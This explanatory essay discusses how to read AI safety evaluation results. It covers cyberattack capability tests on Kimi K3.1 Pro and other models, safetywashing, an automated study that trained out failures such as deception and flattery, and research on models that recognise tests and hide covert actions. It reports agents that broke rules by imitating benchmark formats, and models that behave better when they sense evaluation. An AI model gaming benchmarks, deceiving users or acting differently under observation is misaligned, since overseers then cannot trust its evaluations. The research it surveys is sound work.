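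Refusals need separate treatment because a model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested hacking skills in July 2026, they switched off the American models' safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capabilities (CAISI, 2026).

Developers also test versions of their models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this in the 2025 system cards, or release reports, for Claude 4 and OpenAI's deep research agent. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound, since other prompts, longer runs or different software might reveal more capability. In 2026 Anthropic also gave AISI an early version of its Mythos model, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

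One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), matches the testing effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. It lists further training, better prompts, teams of agents and whichever tools help most. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point, partly because it doesn't explain what resources it assumes those people have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without such details, a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

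### What Kimi's lower hacking score establishes

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and online service, and promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and published the hacking scores with and without the change. Developers rarely publish such comparisons, which makes this one unusually informative.

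Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. The model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, together with the compiled program and a short hint. It has to get the program to run code of its choosing, with the usual defences switched on, and has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models on Moonshot's test:

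| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot traced the skill to two sources, security content in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept ordinary programming tasks, and compared the two versions of the model. The share of tasks solved fell from 90.5% to 81%, so the failure rate doubled. This is good evidence that the removed material had contributed to the skill.

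The score does not show that the released model is unable to hack. It still solved four tasks out of five and did more than twice as well as its predecessor. Extra attempts might also make up for the missing material. As a rough calculation, suppose each attempt has the same chance of success on every task. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the published scores imply a p of about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one:

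| Attempts per task | With the material | As released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 43% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% |

By this calculation, two more attempts would more than cancel the effect of the removal. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released model may fail some of them however often it tries, so the true gain from retrying is probably smaller. But if an attacker can easily try again, there is reason not to read much into a difference of 9.5 points.

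Open weights also enlarge the set H. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls any further training, but anyone who downloads Kimi can train it on whatever they like, including the kind of material that Moonshot removed. A claim that an open model "cannot" do something would have to cover versions retrained by others, and neither published score does.

Moonshot made the more modest claim that it did not want open weights to extend what is possible in hacking. The 9.5 points matter for this claim because, by Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, and the released version scores below it. Moonshot also says the model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. The comparison with DeepSeek supports the claim about open models, though only on one test and without retraining.

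Results for Kimi K3, the predecessor, show that a single test can mislead. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, CAISI and AISI found that K3 never ran code of its choosing. The most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. On Moonshot's test, which has the same goal, K3 succeeded in a third of the tasks. The tests use different software and different rules, so we can't tell what caused the difference. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from ExploitBench alone that K3 was incapable of such attacks.

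Averages can mislead in the same way. On The Last Ones, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true chance is one in ten, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate applies only to an easy target. CAISI notes that the simulated network has no active defenders and that a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

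### Scores for good behaviour

Other safety tests measure how a model behaves, for example whether it lies, flatters the user or helps with a crime when someone disguises the request. A claim that a model is honest is general, like a claim that an agent can explore. Preparing a model specifically for the test therefore makes a good score weaker evidence, as tuning an exploration bonus on one game did.

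Suppose a developer tests honesty with 100 prompts in which a manager tells the model to misstate sales figures. The model lies in 40 of them. The developer then trains it on thousands of similar prompts, and it lies in only 2. The model may have learned to tell the truth under pressure, or it may have learned only to be careful with sales figures. It would score 98% either way. To tell which it learned, the developer would have to test it on a different kind of prompt, such as one in which a student asks it to invent a source.

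A score for good behaviour can also rise because a model has become more capable, without any work on its behaviour. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on several ability tests, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, and more capable models do better because they have learned more of the right answers. A company could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to. Ren and colleagues recommended developing safety metrics that don't simply rise with capability.

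One way to do this is to test the same model before and after a particular change in its training. General capability then stays roughly the same, so most of the difference in scores comes from the change. A large 2026 experiment used this design and also tested whether the improvement went beyond the benchmarks the training had targeted.

### Ten measured failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They studied ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts, social bias and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

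1. The agents started from a shared survey of earlier research. Each one then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. A monitoring program checked the agent's code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that failure and returned the scores. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions.
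5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% therefore gets (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. With three benchmarks, it works out like this:

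| Improvement on each benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

A method that only fits the quirks of one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so an agent could not succeed by making the model useless.

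The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also tested each failure on a second benchmark that they hadn't told the agents about, and the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri is an automated audit in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. The trained models did better on almost every failure in this audit, at each length.

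When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, though, the improvement did not carry over. This is the clearest evidence in the study that aiming at a single measure can raise a score without changing the wider behaviour. Using several benchmarks from different sources seems to prevent much of this, presumably because a shortcut that works on one rarely works on the others.

The audit provides stronger evidence than the held-out benchmark because Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to choose among the leading methods before running the audit and the tests on larger models. They did not use the audit to select anything. They also found that in 10 of 1,601 methods, the agent had broken the rules by building training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of these methods reached the top three.

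Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven failures for which they had proposed any. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of trying many methods than of who has better ideas.

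In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in the audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. These figures are less informative than they look, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not apply to the model's behaviour as a whole.

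All these methods can target only failures that somebody has already described and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well go through afterwards.

### When a model recognises the test

A held-out benchmark protects against training on the test questions, but a model that can tell tests from real use may still behave better in the tests. Even a good result on new questions is then weak evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users. This problem rarely arises with tests of ability, because a model usually has no reason to do worse in real use.

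*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Current models are much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can probably do this better.

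A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition, but there is evidence that some models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. By the standards of most benchmarks, this is an excellent result on held-out tasks.

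However, the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The 0.4% is therefore o3's rate in those tests, and its rate in ordinary use could be higher.

Developers can at least check whether a new training method makes recognition more common. In experiments on larger models and on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that did, even if it improved the audit score. They also rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often, since a model can avoid much bad behaviour by refusing to help.
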